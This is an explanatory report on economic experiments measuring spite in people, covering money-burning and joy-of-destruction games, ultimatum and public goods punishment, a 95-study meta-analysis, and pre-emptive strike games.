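# Spite in Human Experiments: Money Burning, Refused Offers and the Punishment of Cooperators

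## What is spite, and how can an experiment measure it?

A person acts out of spite when they lower someone else's payoff, at a cost to themselves or for no gain, because they value the other's loss, or their own lead over the other, for its own sake. Most of the experimental evidence on people comes from economists, who run games in which volunteers can spend real money to make a stranger poorer. In most of these studies some volunteers do so, but their motives are harder to establish, because people who feel no spite may do the same thing for other reasons.

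Many definitions of spite describe the act and leave the motive open. *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness* (Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues, 2014) collects definitions from several disciplines. Biologists, following W. D. Hamilton, mean any behaviour that harms both the actor and the recipient. Game theorists mean a choice that maximises the difference between two players, such as taking $4 while the other gets $1 when both could have had $5. Marcus and colleagues want the definition to require a cost to the actor, because otherwise spite is hard to distinguish from aggression and sadism. Literary Hub's *On Spite*, an essay for general readers, calls this the strong definition and mentions weaker ones, in which the person only risks harm or gains nothing. This report has to include the no-gain version, because many experimenters let people destroy money at no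 cost to themselves.

Paying to harm someone does not prove that the motive is spite either, since a bystander who pays to have a cheat fined may be enforcing a norm. Martínez and Maner, in *Individual differences in spite predict costly third‐party punishment*, found that people who score higher on spite as a personality trait are more willing to pay for that sort of punishment, so both motives may be present in the same act.

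### One choice, many reasons

Edge's short essay *Antisocial Preferences* describes a simple version of the choice. Two players have $10 each, and each may pay $1 to burn $5 of the other's money. If only one player burns, that player ends with $9 and the other with $5. Someone who cares only about their own money never burns, because they would lose $1 and gain nothing.

A player may burn another player's money out of spite, but there are other possible reasons. The player may be retaliating for harm the other did in an earlier round. Or the player may expect the other to burn and retaliate in advance, which Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, call pre-emptive retaliation. The name is slightly misleading because both players choose at the same moment, so burning does nothing to protect the burner's own money. For that reason, Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in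 *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, distinguish it from a real first strike, which stops the other side from hitting back. A player who dislikes being behind may also burn to close a gap that already exists or that they expect to open.

In their review of these experiments, *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, Jeon and Mago (2026) add less obvious reasons for such behavior. Some people want to enforce norms. In a Japanese study, participants paid to cut donations to shops that had stayed open after the government asked them to close during the Covid pandemic. Others misread the instructions or get bored, and people destroy less when the experimenter gives them something else to do. Some may enjoy having an effect on others, which would explain why the same person can be generous in one game and destructive in the next.

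The wish for rank is hard to classify. A player who wants to look successful to other people is concerned with reputation, but one who privately enjoys having more than their partner, and will pay for it, meets the definition of spite given above.

### The basic games

In a money-burning game, players may destroy one another's earnings but gain no money by doing so. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put four people at separated computers and let them bet for ten rounds. Two of them received larger stakes and then a gift because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Each player could then "eliminate" the others' money at a price of 0.02 to 0.25 units of their own per unit removed.

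The joy-of-destruction game is a money-burning game in which players have equal expected starting incomes. Abbink and Sadrieh paid students to evaluate magazine advertisements, drew the number of advertisements at random for each player, and after each round let players destroy up to 80 cents of a partner's earnings for free. The pairs stayed together for eight or ten rounds, so feuds could develop. Abbink and Herrmann (2009), in *The moral costs of nastiness*, shortened the game to one round and charged players for destroying money.

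In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A refusal therefore costs the responder the amount offered and costs the proposer the rest. A responder who turns down 2 out of 10 gives up 2 to take 8 from the proposer, paying 0.25 for each unit the proposer loses.

In a public goods game, each member of a group chooses how much of their money to put in a common fund. In a group of four where each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every member, the contributor gets back 0.4 and the group gets 1.6 in total. The group earns the most when everyone contributes everything, but each member earns the most by keeping their own money. Many experimenters add a second stage in which players see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. Antisocial punishment is paying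 to reduce the earnings of someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more.

### Writing the motive down

Economists often describe these preferences with a formula from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two players, i and j, with money payoffs x_i and x_j, the satisfaction of player i is

U_i = x_i − α · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β · max(x_i − x_j, 0)

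The first term is the player's own money. The second subtracts alpha for each unit by which the player is behind the other, and the third subtracts beta for each unit by which the player is ahead. A player with a positive alpha dislikes being behind, while one with a negative alpha would be glad to see a richer partner get even richer. A player with a positive beta dislikes being ahead, one with a beta of zero does not care about a lead, and one with a negative beta enjoys it. When both numbers are positive, the player is inequity-averse and wants the gap closed in either case. A spiteful player has a positive alpha and a negative beta, and so prefers the other to have less whether the player is behind or ahead.

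The formula gives a price at which each type will burn. Suppose each unit of harm costs the burner c. A player who is behind pays c and narrows the gap by 1 − c, so burning is worthwhile when alpha exceeds c/(1 − c). A player who is level or ahead pays c and widens the lead by 1 − c, so burning is worthwhile when beta is below −c/(1 − c). At a price of 1 for 5, alpha must exceed 0.25 or beta must be below −0.25. Burning at the same price therefore reflects a dislike of being behind in a poorer player and a taste for being ahead in an equal or richer one, so an experimenter who does not control starting incomes cannot tell which motive caused it.

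The ultimatum game is less useful for detecting spite. A responder offered a share s, smaller than half, gets a utility of s − α(1 − 2s) from accepting and zero from refusing, so they refuse when s is below α/(1 + 2α). With an alpha of 1, they refuse any offer below a third. Beta does not appear in the expression because a refusal leaves both players with nothing and so can never put the responder ahead.

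Fehr and Schmidt assumed for convenience that beta is never negative. They wrote that people who like being ahead "clearly exist", but argued that such people hardly change the outcome of the games under study. In a footnote they worked out what antisocial punishment would require. Harm to one member of a group of n counts for only 1/(n − 1) of the comparison, so a free rider punishes a contributor only if beta ≤ −(n − 1) · c/(1 − c), where c is the price of punishment. For four players and a price of 0.5, beta would have to be −3 or lower, which they found implausible. At a price of 0.2, the threshold is −0.75.

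Intentions are missing from the formula. It has only final payoffs in it, so an insulting offer and an identical offer drawn by lot look the same, although responders accept less from a lottery than from a person. Jeon and Mago propose a longer function with room for this. Their symbols clash with Fehr and Schmidt's, so a and b replace two of them below:

U_i = (E_i − c_i d_i − δ_j d_j) + s(π_i, π_j) + a_i d_i + b_i δ_i d_i + r_i(d_j) d_i

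Here d is 1 if a player destroys and 0 if not, E_i is player i's starting income, c_i is the cost of destroying, and δ is the amount destroyed. The bracket is the player's final money, π_i. The term s covers comparison with the other player's money, as in Fehr and Schmidt. The term a is pleasure in the act itself, b is pleasure that grows with the damage, and r is the urge to respond to what the other player has done or will probably do. To measure a and b, an experimenter has to design the game so that the other terms drop out.

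### Switching motives off

Several design features help an experiment measure spite. In one-shot play, two strangers meet only once, so they have no earlier injury to avenge and no later reward or revenge to plan for. Anonymity removes concern for reputation; Zizzo and Oswald put screens between their subjects and let them out of the building one by one. Real money makes the harm real, though Jeon and Mago judge its effect to be modest, since people destroy slightly less when the stakes are real and respond to price and income in much the same way. In *A behavioral measure for spite*, Romanowich, Wilson and colleagues offered hypothetical rewards and had people choose whether to harm someone they disliked. Using a disliked acquaintance is more worrying than using hypothetical rewards, because it brings in old quarrels that one-shot games between strangers are designed to exclude.

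Charging players to burn other people's money screens out those who would burn because they are indifferent or careless, and it measures how strong the motive is. But players do not always pay the stated price. Zizzo and Oswald raised any negative final balance to zero, so a player who expected to go bankrupt could burn for nothing. About three in ten burners did end below zero before this adjustment, but the amounts they burned did not differ significantly from those burned by solvent players.

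Some design features remove reasons not to harm others without changing the reasons to harm them. In Abbink and Sadrieh's hidden treatment, chance also destroyed up to €1.60 of each player's earnings, so victims could rarely be sure whether another player was responsible. People destroyed far more when hidden in this way. The increase may be spite that shame or fear of revenge in the next round would otherwise have restrained, but hiding the destruction does not rule out pre-emptive retaliation, as Abbink and Sadrieh acknowledged.

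If only one player can destroy money, that player cannot be acting out of fear that someone else will destroy theirs. *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2000) reports an early experiment with a related design. Everyone chose, but only the decisions of one randomly drawn player took effect, so a player whose choice counted could be sure that nobody else's did.

The strategy method is even more informative. The experimenter asks people in advance what they would do in each possible case, then carries out their answer for the case that occurs. Staněk and colleagues used it with 300 students in Czechia. Each player had 60 crowns and could burn 30 of a partner's for free. They first played the ordinary simultaneous game. Then, with a new partner, they stated whether they would burn if that partner had burned in the first game, and whether they would if the partner had not.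 In a separate decision, each player had 30 crowns and could burn 30 belonging to someone with 60, who was in another session and could not retaliate.

Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, an inequity-averse player facing those choices copies the partner. If the partner burned, a player who does not burn ends with 30 against the partner's 60, while burning leaves both with 30, so anyone with a positive alpha burns. If the partner did not burn, burning turns 60 each into 60 against 30, so anyone with a positive beta leaves the money alone. A reciprocal player also copies the partner, returning harm for harm and kindness for kindness. The two types differ when the partner is richer and inactive, because the inequity-averse player burns to equalize incomes, while the reciprocal player has no action to respond to and does not burn. A spiteful player burns in every case, even when a partner with equal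 income has not burned.

| Rival motive | Feature that switches it off | What the feature leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation for earlier harm | One-shot game with a stranger | Expected harm in the same round |
| Pre-emptive retaliation | Unilateral destruction, or the strategy-method case in which the partner did not burn | Dislike of being behind, if incomes differ |
| Dislike of being behind | Equal incomes, together with a partner who cannot burn | Taste for being ahead |
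| Anger at an unfair offer | An offer drawn by lot | Dislike of being behind |
| Standing in other people's eyes | Anonymity | Private satisfaction in a lead |
| Norm enforcement | A target who has had no chance to break a norm | Norms that players bring with them |
| Boredom | A paid task alongside the game | Curiosity |
| Wish to have an effect | A chance to give as well as to burn | People who enjoy both |
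| Guessing what the experimenter wants | Neutral wording, an unrelated experiment first | Knowledge of being in a study |
| Error | Practice, spoken explanation, several choices that have to agree | Mistakes that happen to look consistent |

The third row requires both of its conditions. Equal starting incomes do not rule out the dislike of being behind as a motive if the partner can burn money too, because a player who expects to lose money also expects to end up poorer than the partner. A joy-of-destruction game in which both players can destroy is therefore not a clean test, though it is cleaner than Zizzo and Oswald's.

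### What no design removes

Giving participants a way to destroy money suggests the idea to them. Abbink and Sadrieh weakened this suggestion by embedding the choice in a longer, duller task, and Staněk and colleagues did so by placing it after another full experiment. Some suggestion remains, because an experiment cannot measure this behavior without offering the option.

Experimenters must decide whether to charge players for burning another person's money. If burning is free, a purely selfish player is indifferent and may burn on a whim, but a charge deters people whose spite is weak, so the experiment misses them. Staněk and colleagues tried both versions on 20 people each and chose free burning because the choices varied more. To detect indifferent players, they checked whether each person's four yes-or-no choices were consistent. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would have only a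 one in sixteen chance of burning all four times, and would usually produce a pattern that fits no type. Only 2 percent of their subjects produced such a pattern.

The last difficulty is that in a two-player game, every unit the other player loses also adds a unit to one's own lead. Suppose one person enjoys the lead and has satisfaction x_i + g(x_i − x_j), while another doesn't care about comparisons but dislikes the other player having money, and has satisfaction x_i − h·x_j. Dividing the first expression by 1 + g gives the second, with h equal to g/(1 + g), so a person with a g of 0.25 and a person with an h of 0.2 will make the same choice at every price and every income. An experimenter can identify someone who merely wants to rank first, because that person has no reason to burn the money of a partner who is already poorer. But these choices can't distinguish a wish for the widest possible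 lead from a wish to do harm, and Staněk and colleagues count both as spite without trying to separate them.

Spite can also be measured with a questionnaire. Marcus and colleagues wrote 31 statements about hurting someone at some cost to oneself, had students and other adults rate their agreement from 1 to 5, and kept the 17 that worked best. The answers don't depend on a price or on what a partner might do, but they reveal spite only as far as people recognize it in themselves and are willing to admit it.

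## How often do people destroy a stranger's money when they gain nothing by it?

In some experiments hardly anyone destroys a stranger's money, while in others most players do. On average, players destroy money in about three decisions in ten, but the games differ so much that this average means little on its own.

### Burning undeserved money

Zizzo and Oswald ran 29 four-person sessions at the University of Warwick in 1998. Most of the 116 players were students, and a few were support staff such as switchboard operators. A year later they added five sessions in Oxford at the highest price of burning.

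In each of the ten betting rounds, a player received 100 doblons, an invented currency worth 0.6 pence each, and chose how many to stake. The computer then drew a number from one to three. If it drew a one, the player kept the stake and won twice that amount. Otherwise, the player lost the stake. The average gain from a bet was therefore zero, so betting made players' earnings more unequal without raising them on average.

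The two players favored for their surnames got 130 doblons a round and then the gift of 500. In total they received 800 more than the others, and everyone could see this on their screen. When the burning began, the favored players had about £11 on average and the others about £6. Each player then saw a grid of all four players' earnings and could enter an amount to remove from each. Before confirming, they could try as many combinations as they liked and see what each would cost.

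At Warwick, 62.5 percent of the players burned other players' money, and the average player lost 48.7 percent of their earnings. Zizzo and Oswald worried that some players had misunderstood the game, but the share of burners hardly changed when they dropped the ten whose questionnaires suggested confusion. In about half of the sessions they also explained aloud that nobody could gain money by eliminating another player's. Among players who seemed to understand the game, a smaller share burned after hearing this explanation (58 percent instead of 67), but the amount burned was larger (58 percent of earnings instead of 46). A few people probably burned by mistake, but confusion cannot account for most of the burning.

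About the same share of players burned money at a price of 0.25 as at 0.02, although Zizzo and Oswald had expected almost nobody to burn at the higher price. The average amount burned fell from 940 doblons at the three lower prices to 525 at the highest. It fell by less than the price rose, so players spent more of their own money on burning when it was expensive, giving up an average of 14.6 percent of their earnings at 0.25. Someone who only mildly disliked other people's wealth should burn when it costs two pence per pound destroyed and stop when it costs twenty-five. Either most burners felt strongly enough to pay both prices, or they had other reasons, such as expecting other players to burn their money.

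The richest players lost the most money to burning. Among the two poorer players in each Warwick group, 81 percent burned at least as much of the richest other player's money as of the second richest's, and at least as much of the second richest's as of the third's. Among the two richer players, 71 percent did so. Rich victims have more to lose, so even random burning would cost them more. To account for this, Zizzo and Oswald simulated random burning thirty times. The correlation between a victim's rank in wealth and their rank in losses averaged 0.16 in the simulations and was 0.58 among the Warwick players.

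The source of the money seems to have mattered as well as the amount. Zizzo and Oswald estimated that unfavored players burned about 1 doblon for each extra doblon the victim had received as a favor and about 0.65 for each one won by betting. Favored players burned about 0.4 for each extra doblon received as a favor and 0.8 for each one won by betting. Zizzo and Oswald concluded that the unfavored players resented the unfairness, while some of the favored players were retaliating against people they expected to burn their money. These estimates are uncertain because nearly all the rich players were also favored, which makes it hard to separate the effect of players' wealth from the effect of whether they deserved it.

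About 15 percent of the favored burners destroyed at least as much of the poorer players' money as of the other favored player's, and none of the unfavored burners did this. Burning a poorer player's money cannot narrow the gap between that player and the burner, so these choices come closest to spite, although fear of having their own money burned could also explain them.

### Destruction between equals

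The people who burned money in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment may have been reacting to unfair incomes. Abbink and Sadrieh removed that motive by giving their 40 players, all students at Tilburg University, equal expected incomes.

In the open treatment, players could see exactly how much their partner had destroyed. They destroyed money in 8.5 percent of decisions, mostly in the early rounds. In the hidden treatment, where chance also destroyed some of the money, players did so in 39.4 percent of decisions, and the rate did not decline over time. They destroyed about a fifth of the maximum amount.

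Abbink and Sadrieh found no significant link between income and destruction, and in the hidden treatment the players with the middle income destroyed the most. If people were destroying money because they expected to be poorer than their partner, the players with the lowest income should have destroyed the most, since a player with only one advertisement to evaluate had a two-thirds chance of earning less than their partner.

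In both treatments destruction jumped in the final round, when the victim could no longer retaliate. This suggests that some players had held back for fear of revenge. But the experiment had only 20 independent pairs, because the 40 students kept the same partners throughout.

In *The moral costs of nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann had people play the game only once, and players could pay 1 to destroy 5 of another player's money. According to Jeon and Mago, 10 percent did so when the victim would know who was responsible, and 25.8 percent did so when chance might have destroyed the money anyway. The game ended there, so fear of revenge cannot explain the difference. More likely, people feel less guilty or ashamed when they have an excuse.

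In both of these experiments, each player could also have their own money destroyed. Abbink, Masclet and van Veelen (2011), in *Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences*, let only one player in each pair destroy money. They recruited 318 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Rennes and made half of them deciders. Each decider answered a series of questions in which the two players' incomes varied, and in each one could pay 10 points to remove 50 from the other player. The experimenters then picked one question at random and paid out the result.

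The deciders burned the other player's money in 25.2 percent of cases. They burned more often when the two players had 50 points each than when they were behind by any amount. When they were far ahead, a third or more of them burned. Abbink and colleagues found that 26 deciders burned more often when ahead than when behind, and 12 did the reverse. About 39 percent of the deciders never burned. Burning by a decider who is level or ahead, and who cannot be burned in return, fits the definition of spite well.

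But the pattern reversed when the experimenters described the same choice differently. In the first version, for example, both players had 50 points, and the decider could pay 10 to remove the other player's 50. In the second version, the decider had 40 points and the other player had none, and the decider could gain 10 by giving the other player 50. Refusing to give left the players with 40 and 0, the same result as burning in the first version. The deciders refused in 24 percent of cases, almost the same rate as before, but now they refused more often when they were behind.

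People who cared only about the final incomes would have chosen the same way in both versions. The wording did not change how often people chose the harmful option, but it changed whom they harmed. Abbink and colleagues suggest that an offer to destroy makes people think about winning, while an offer to create income makes them think about fairness. The passive players wrongly expected the deciders to be envious in both versions, and Abbink and colleagues say they had expected the same.

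### The average over 95 studies

Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined the results of 95 studies with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. They included experiments in which people could reduce others' income with no prospect of making money from it. For each treatment they calculated the share of decisions in which players destroyed something and the amount destroyed as a share of the maximum possible.

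On average, players destroyed something in about 30 percent of decisions. Across all decisions, including those in which they destroyed nothing, they destroyed about 20 percent of the maximum. This suggests that when players did destroy money, they destroyed roughly two-thirds of what they could.

| Kind of game | What players can do | Decisions to destroy | Share of maximum destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
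| Vendetta | Take turns stealing from each other, at a cost | 60% | 51% |
| Contest | Sabotage a rival for a prize | 48% | 15% |
| Coordination | Disable an opponent, or agree with others on a victim | 39% | 39% |
| Joy of destruction | Destroy money when expected incomes are equal | 34% | 29% |
| Allocation | Choose a split that leaves the other with less | 25% | 21% |
| Money burning | Destroy money when incomes may differ | 23% | 16% |
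| Social dilemma with counter-punishment | Punish, then punish the punishers | 14% | 6% |

The highest rate in the table comes from a vendetta game, where a player who steals may be taking revenge for the previous turn, so it is not a measure of spite. The contest figure is also hard to interpret, because sabotage can help a player win the prize. Karakostas and colleagues subtracted the profitable amount of sabotage when they calculated how much players destroyed. They did not correct the share of decisions in this way, which may be one reason it is so much higher than the amount.

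The joy-of-destruction rate is higher than the money-burning rate, even though equal incomes remove one reason to destroy money. The two figures come from different experiments, with different prices, instructions and people, so the gap does not mean that equality makes people more destructive.

Karakostas and colleagues excluded ultimatum games because another meta-analysis already covered them, and because proposers usually make offers high enough to avoid refusal, so the refusal rate is a poor guide to how willing people are to refuse. They also excluded public goods games with a single round of punishment, because a player who punishes an average contributor might be spiteful or might hope for a larger contribution next time, and many papers do not separate the two.

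The meta-analysis leaves out second-price auctions for a similar reason. In these auctions the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so someone who expects to lose can bid high to make the winner pay more. People also overbid because they misunderstand the rules, and there was no agreed way to tell spite from confusion. The meta-analysis also excludes experiments that used hypothetical money or deception, which rules out a good deal of work in psychology.

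The share of decisions to destroy ranged from zero in some treatments to 88 percent in others. Karakostas and colleagues estimated that in every kind of game, more than 70 percent of the variation came from real differences between experiments rather than from chance. The average is precise, with a confidence interval of 27 to 32 percent, but it is a poor prediction of what the next experiment will find. Their estimates imply that the true rates have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. They advise readers to pay more attention to the figures for each kind of game than to the overall average.

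### What raises and lowers the rate

To find out why the rates differ, Karakostas and colleagues ran regressions that compare treatments while holding other features constant, such as the kind of game and the region. They did this for all the studies, and then for only the 51 studies of joy of destruction and money burning.

Players destroyed money less often when incomes were set fairly, meaning that players had equal starting incomes or equal pay for equal effort. With statistical controls, the difference was about 9 percentage points in both sets of studies. In the raw averages, however, players destroyed money slightly more often under fair procedures, 31 percent of the time against 26 percent.

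Experiments that vary fairness directly are more convincing. Grosch and Rau (2020), in *Procedural Unfair Wage Differentials and Their Effects on Unethical Behavior*, had people do a task, then paid a randomly selected half according to their performance and the rest nothing. The unpaid workers then played a joy-of-destruction game and destroyed significantly more than unpaid workers did under non-discriminatory procedures. This held regardless of how well they had performed or how much they disliked inequality in general. Their victims were coworkers who had not designed the pay system.

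In an experiment by Gangadharan, Grossman and Vecci (2021) that Jeon and Mago review, poorer players burned less when they could raise their income, particularly when they could do it by effort rather than luck. Earning money by effort doesn't always protect people, though. In a study of Bolivian dairy farmers by Zeballos (2018), which Jeon and Mago also describe, the burning rate was 55 percent and the more productive farmers were the likelier targets.

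The effect of inequality is less clear. Karakostas and colleagues expected people who started out poorer through no fault of their own to destroy more, but found no good evidence of this. They suggest that poorer players may destroy less because they expect richer players to leave them alone. The studies may also be too different to compare. Zizzo and Oswald likewise found that how much players burned was related to their victims' earnings but not to their own.

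In the joy-of-destruction and money-burning studies, charging people to destroy a stranger's money lowered the share who chose to do so by about 6 percentage points, but had no clear effect on the amount destroyed. Prices were too hard to compare across experiments, so the regressions only distinguish free from costly destruction and cannot show how people respond to a higher price.

In the same studies, people destroyed money about 13 percentage points more often in one-shot games than in repeated ones. Fear of revenge is an obvious explanation, and it fits the jump in destruction that Abbink and Sadrieh saw in the final round.

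The evidence that being seen deters people is weaker than their experiment would suggest. Destruction was no less common in treatments where the victim could tell who was responsible than in treatments where nobody could. It was about 20 percentage points less common when other people could see it, but only four of the 346 treatments in the meta-analysis's breakdown were of this kind. Being able to hide may still increase destruction within a single experiment, where everything else stays the same, but the studies as a whole do not confirm this.

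Across all the games, the rate of destruction was about 10 points lower in the Americas and 13 points lower in Asia and the Pacific than in Europe. When Karakostas and colleagues looked only at joy-of-destruction and money-burning games, these gaps shrank by more than half and were no longer statistically significant. People destroyed more in field and online experiments than in laboratory ones.

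Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014) found more destruction where resources were scarcer when they played a joy-of-destruction game with livestock herders in southern Namibia. The herders came from two areas with similar cultures and politics but different amounts of grazing. Jeon and Mago report that 40 percent of herders from the poorer land paid to destroy a partner's money, compared with 23.3 percent from the better land. In both areas, herders who expected their partner to destroy were much more likely to do it themselves. Among those who did not expect it, the rate was 22 percent on the poorer land and 7 percent on the better land, so fear that the partner would destroy does not explain the whole difference.

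The herders were not assigned to their land at random, so the two groups may differ in ways that the researchers did not measure. The same is true of Saleh's (2020) study of Syrian refugees, which found more destruction in the camp districts with fewer facilities. Lohmann and colleagues (2023) had a better comparison, because they surveyed the same Chinese university students before and after the Covid-19 outbreak. Students with more exposure to the virus became more antisocial, while their generosity, patience and attitude to risk did not change in the same way. This was a health shock rather than poverty, but it is some evidence that hardship can change how people treat strangers.

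Almås and colleagues (2025) ran joy-of-destruction games at different temperatures. Jeon and Mago report that extreme heat made destructive choices significantly more common, and suggest that climate shocks might therefore make people more antisocial. They don't give the size of the effect or say whether it was the same for all participants, and one set of experiments is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

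**Deciding in a group.** The largest of these later studies, by Bauer and colleagues (2024), had more than 10,000 participants, including students, adolescents and nationally representative samples of adults. About 4 percent destroyed a stranger's money when deciding alone, compared with about 13 percent when deciding in a group. Jeon and Mago attribute the difference to shared responsibility, since people can feel less to blame for harm when their choice is only part of a group decision. Destruction fell when other people could see the choices or when group members had to justify them to one another.

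The rate for people deciding alone is far below the 34 percent average for joy-of-destruction games in the meta-analysis, and even the group rate is less than half that average. The wording of the choice can lower the rate further. When Müller, Schwieren and Spitzer (2022) described destruction as damage to property the whole group owned, almost nobody chose it.

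## Do people burn money out of spite or because they expect to be burned?

Many of the burning rates in the previous section come from games in which both players could burn, so they don't show how many burners were spiteful and how many expected to be burned themselves.

### Sorting players by their answers

Staněk and colleagues sorted their 300 students by the pattern of their burning decisions. Spiteful players burned in every case. Reciprocal and inequality-averse players both copied their partner, and differed only in how they treated a richer partner who could not act. The fourth type, called nice, never burned.

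To describe the reciprocal player, they used a formula with a term for kindness, which Fehr and Schmidt's formula lacks:

U_i = x_i + θ · k_ij · k_ji

Here k_ij is player i's kindness to player j, k_ji is the kindness that i expects from j, and θ is how much i cares about returning like for like. Kindness is the money a player leaves the other, minus the average of what they could have left. Leaving a partner's 60 crowns alone scores 15, and burning 30 of them scores −15. If player i thinks the partner will burn with probability p, the partner's expected kindness is 15 − 30p, and burning changes i's satisfaction by θ(900p − 450). Because burning is free, this change is positive whenever p is above one half, however small θ is. An inactive partner has no choice to make, so their kindness is zero and a reciprocal player has no reason to burn their money.

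Two reciprocal players will both burn if they expect to be burned, and neither will burn if both expect not to be. Two inequality-averse players behave in much the same way, but a lower chance of being burned is enough to make them burn. They burn once p, the probability that the other player burns, exceeds β/(α + β), which is below one half for anyone who minds being behind more than being ahead.

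| Type | Share of all students | Share of those who burned in the ordinary game |
|---|---|---|
| Nice | 45.3% | 0% |
| Reciprocal | 45% | 57.7% |
| Inequality-averse | 6% | 7.7% |
| Spiteful | 1.7% | 19.2% |
| Inconsistent | 2% | 15.4% |

In the ordinary simultaneous game, 8.6 percent of the students, about 26 people, burned money. Fifteen of them were reciprocal and five were spiteful. Spiteful players were much more common among the burners than among all the students, but still a minority of them. Most reciprocal players did not burn, presumably because they expected their partner not to burn either.

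After the ordinary game, each student estimated how likely their partner was to have burned, and earned more for an accurate answer. Among the 153 students who copied their partner, each extra percentage point of expected burning raised the chance of burning by about half a point. Just over half of all the students would have burned if they had known that their partner had, so the burning rate could have been about six times higher without anyone becoming more spiteful. Experimenters who see more burning in one group than another can't conclude from that alone that the group is more spiteful, since its members may only be more suspicious.

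Staněk and colleagues also tested whether people burn more when they can hide it. Some students played a version in which chance could also cut a player's earnings to 30 crowns. With 300 students, the experiment had a 93 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Abbink and Herrmann's one-shot game, but burning did not differ significantly between the versions. Staněk and colleagues take this as a first sign that motives other than spite played a part. It is a weak sign, because being able to hide could encourage a vengeful player as much as a spiteful one.

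### Limits of the sorting

Burning was free, so price cannot explain why so few players were spiteful. But the 45 percent who count as reciprocal only had to say that they would take revenge at no cost to themselves, and some of them might not have chosen revenge if it had cost 6 crowns.

The estimate of spite is based on five people in a sample of 300, which is compatible with a true share of about 0.5 to 4 percent. The five scored lower than the others on an empathy questionnaire, which is some reason to think that they were really spiteful and had not just clicked carelessly.

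The students were Czechs and Slovaks aged 19 to 30, and 64 percent studied economics or business. Their 60 crowns were worth about €2.30, or half an hour's pay for unskilled student work. The burning rate was low among these students, and other populations may contain more spiteful people. The questions may also have encouraged students to copy their partner, since being asked what they would do if the partner burned money, and then what they would do if the partner did not, suggests that the answers should differ.

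### Does expecting harm cause harm?

Other experimenters have found the same link between expecting to be burned and burning. Jeon and Mago report that in Abbink and Herrmann's experiment, 85.7 percent of the burners in the open treatment expected their partner to burn, compared with 56.3 percent in the hidden one. Since 10 percent of players burned in the open treatment and 25.8 percent in the hidden one, about 1 percent of all players burned without expecting to be burned when their victim would know, and about 11 percent did so when they could hide. These players, whom fear and revenge explain least well, account for most of the increase that hiding produced.

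Among the Namibian herders who expected their partner to destroy their money, 93 percent of those from the poorer land and 69 percent of those from the better land destroyed their partner's money. But people often assume that others are like them, so spiteful players may expect to be burned because they want to burn. The students in the Czech experiment estimated the threat after choosing whether to burn, so some may also have exaggerated it to justify burning.

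A more convincing test is to change the threat of being burned and see whether people respond. In *Spite and preemptive retaliation after tournaments*, Jauernig and Uhl (2019) let players commit themselves not to burn. According to Staněk and colleagues, people harmed partners who had not committed more often than partners who had. Someone facing a committed partner has nothing to fear, so this is good evidence that some burning is pre-emptive retaliation. But the commitment also shows goodwill, and people may have spared those partners out of gratitude. The design does not show how many people burn pre-emptively, or whether those who do are reciprocal or inequality-averse.

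### Striking first for protection

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a game in which, unlike in money burning, harming the other player protects one's own money. Two players received 1,500 yen each, and either could press a button within 60 seconds. The first to press paid 100 yen and took 1,000 yen away from the other player, who could then not strike back. If neither pressed, both kept all their money.

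Almost half of the players pressed the button when both had one, but only one person out of 26 did when the other player had none. Jeon and Mago report that most players who had chosen to strike switched to a defensive option when the game offered one, which a spiteful player would have had no reason to do.

A player can strike in this game without feeling any ill will. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, point out that if both players strike, each has about an even chance of being first. A player who cares only about money should then strike if they think the other's probability of striking is above 2c/(c + D), where c is the cost of striking and D is the victim's loss. At the original stakes, this threshold is only 18 percent.

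Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi repeated the game with 176 Japanese students and less severe damage in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017). The strike rate fell to 19.3 percent. This fits the idea that people strike less when they have less to fear, though the results of all three versions together fit it less well.

| Version | Cost of striking | Victim's loss | Fear needed to justify a strike | Players who struck |
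|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 100 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | About 50%, and 30% in a second study |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 100 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19.3% |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 100 yen | 400 yen | 40% | About 40% |

Players in the last version needed the strongest suspicion to justify a strike, but they struck more often than players in the second. The groups' expectations probably differed for reasons that have little to do with the stakes.

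The 2017 experimenters also asked players about their motives. Those who had struck said they had worried more that their partner would strike first, averaging 5.47 on a seven-point scale against 3.72 for the rest. All the players rated how satisfied they would be if both held back and kept 1,000 yen, and if they struck first and kept 900 to the other's 500. Of the 34 strikers, five preferred the second outcome, as a spiteful person would, seventeen preferred the first, and twelve rated them equally. Fear was clearly the main motive for the seventeen, but the answers of the twelve could fit either fear or spite.

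In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round a player could "deactivate" the other, who lost all their earnings, could earn much less from then on and could no longer strike. They found a strong fear of nastiness but no pure nastiness. Jeon and Mago report that nobody struck when only one player had the power to, and that the rate was 77.8 percent when both did. Abbink puts the top rate at up to 80 percent in a later paper. Most strikes came in the first round, and pairs who got through it peacefully went on to trust each other more.

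*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) adds weapons to the game. Players could buy "tokens" that worked as rockets, and only a player with more of them could strike without also being destroyed. When both players could see each other's rockets, a strike occurred in 13 of 29 pairs. In two of the treatments, 82 percent of buyers said afterwards that they had bought rockets for protection, and fewer than 5 percent said they wanted to attack.

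In the final round a strike could no longer protect anyone, so it amounted to burning money. Five players with visible rockets held an advantage, and three of them paid AU$1.50 to strike. Abbink, Dong and Huang say this may be spite, although none of the three said they enjoyed hurting the other player. Each of the three had also watched the other player arm for up to twelve rounds, so resentment is as likely an explanation.

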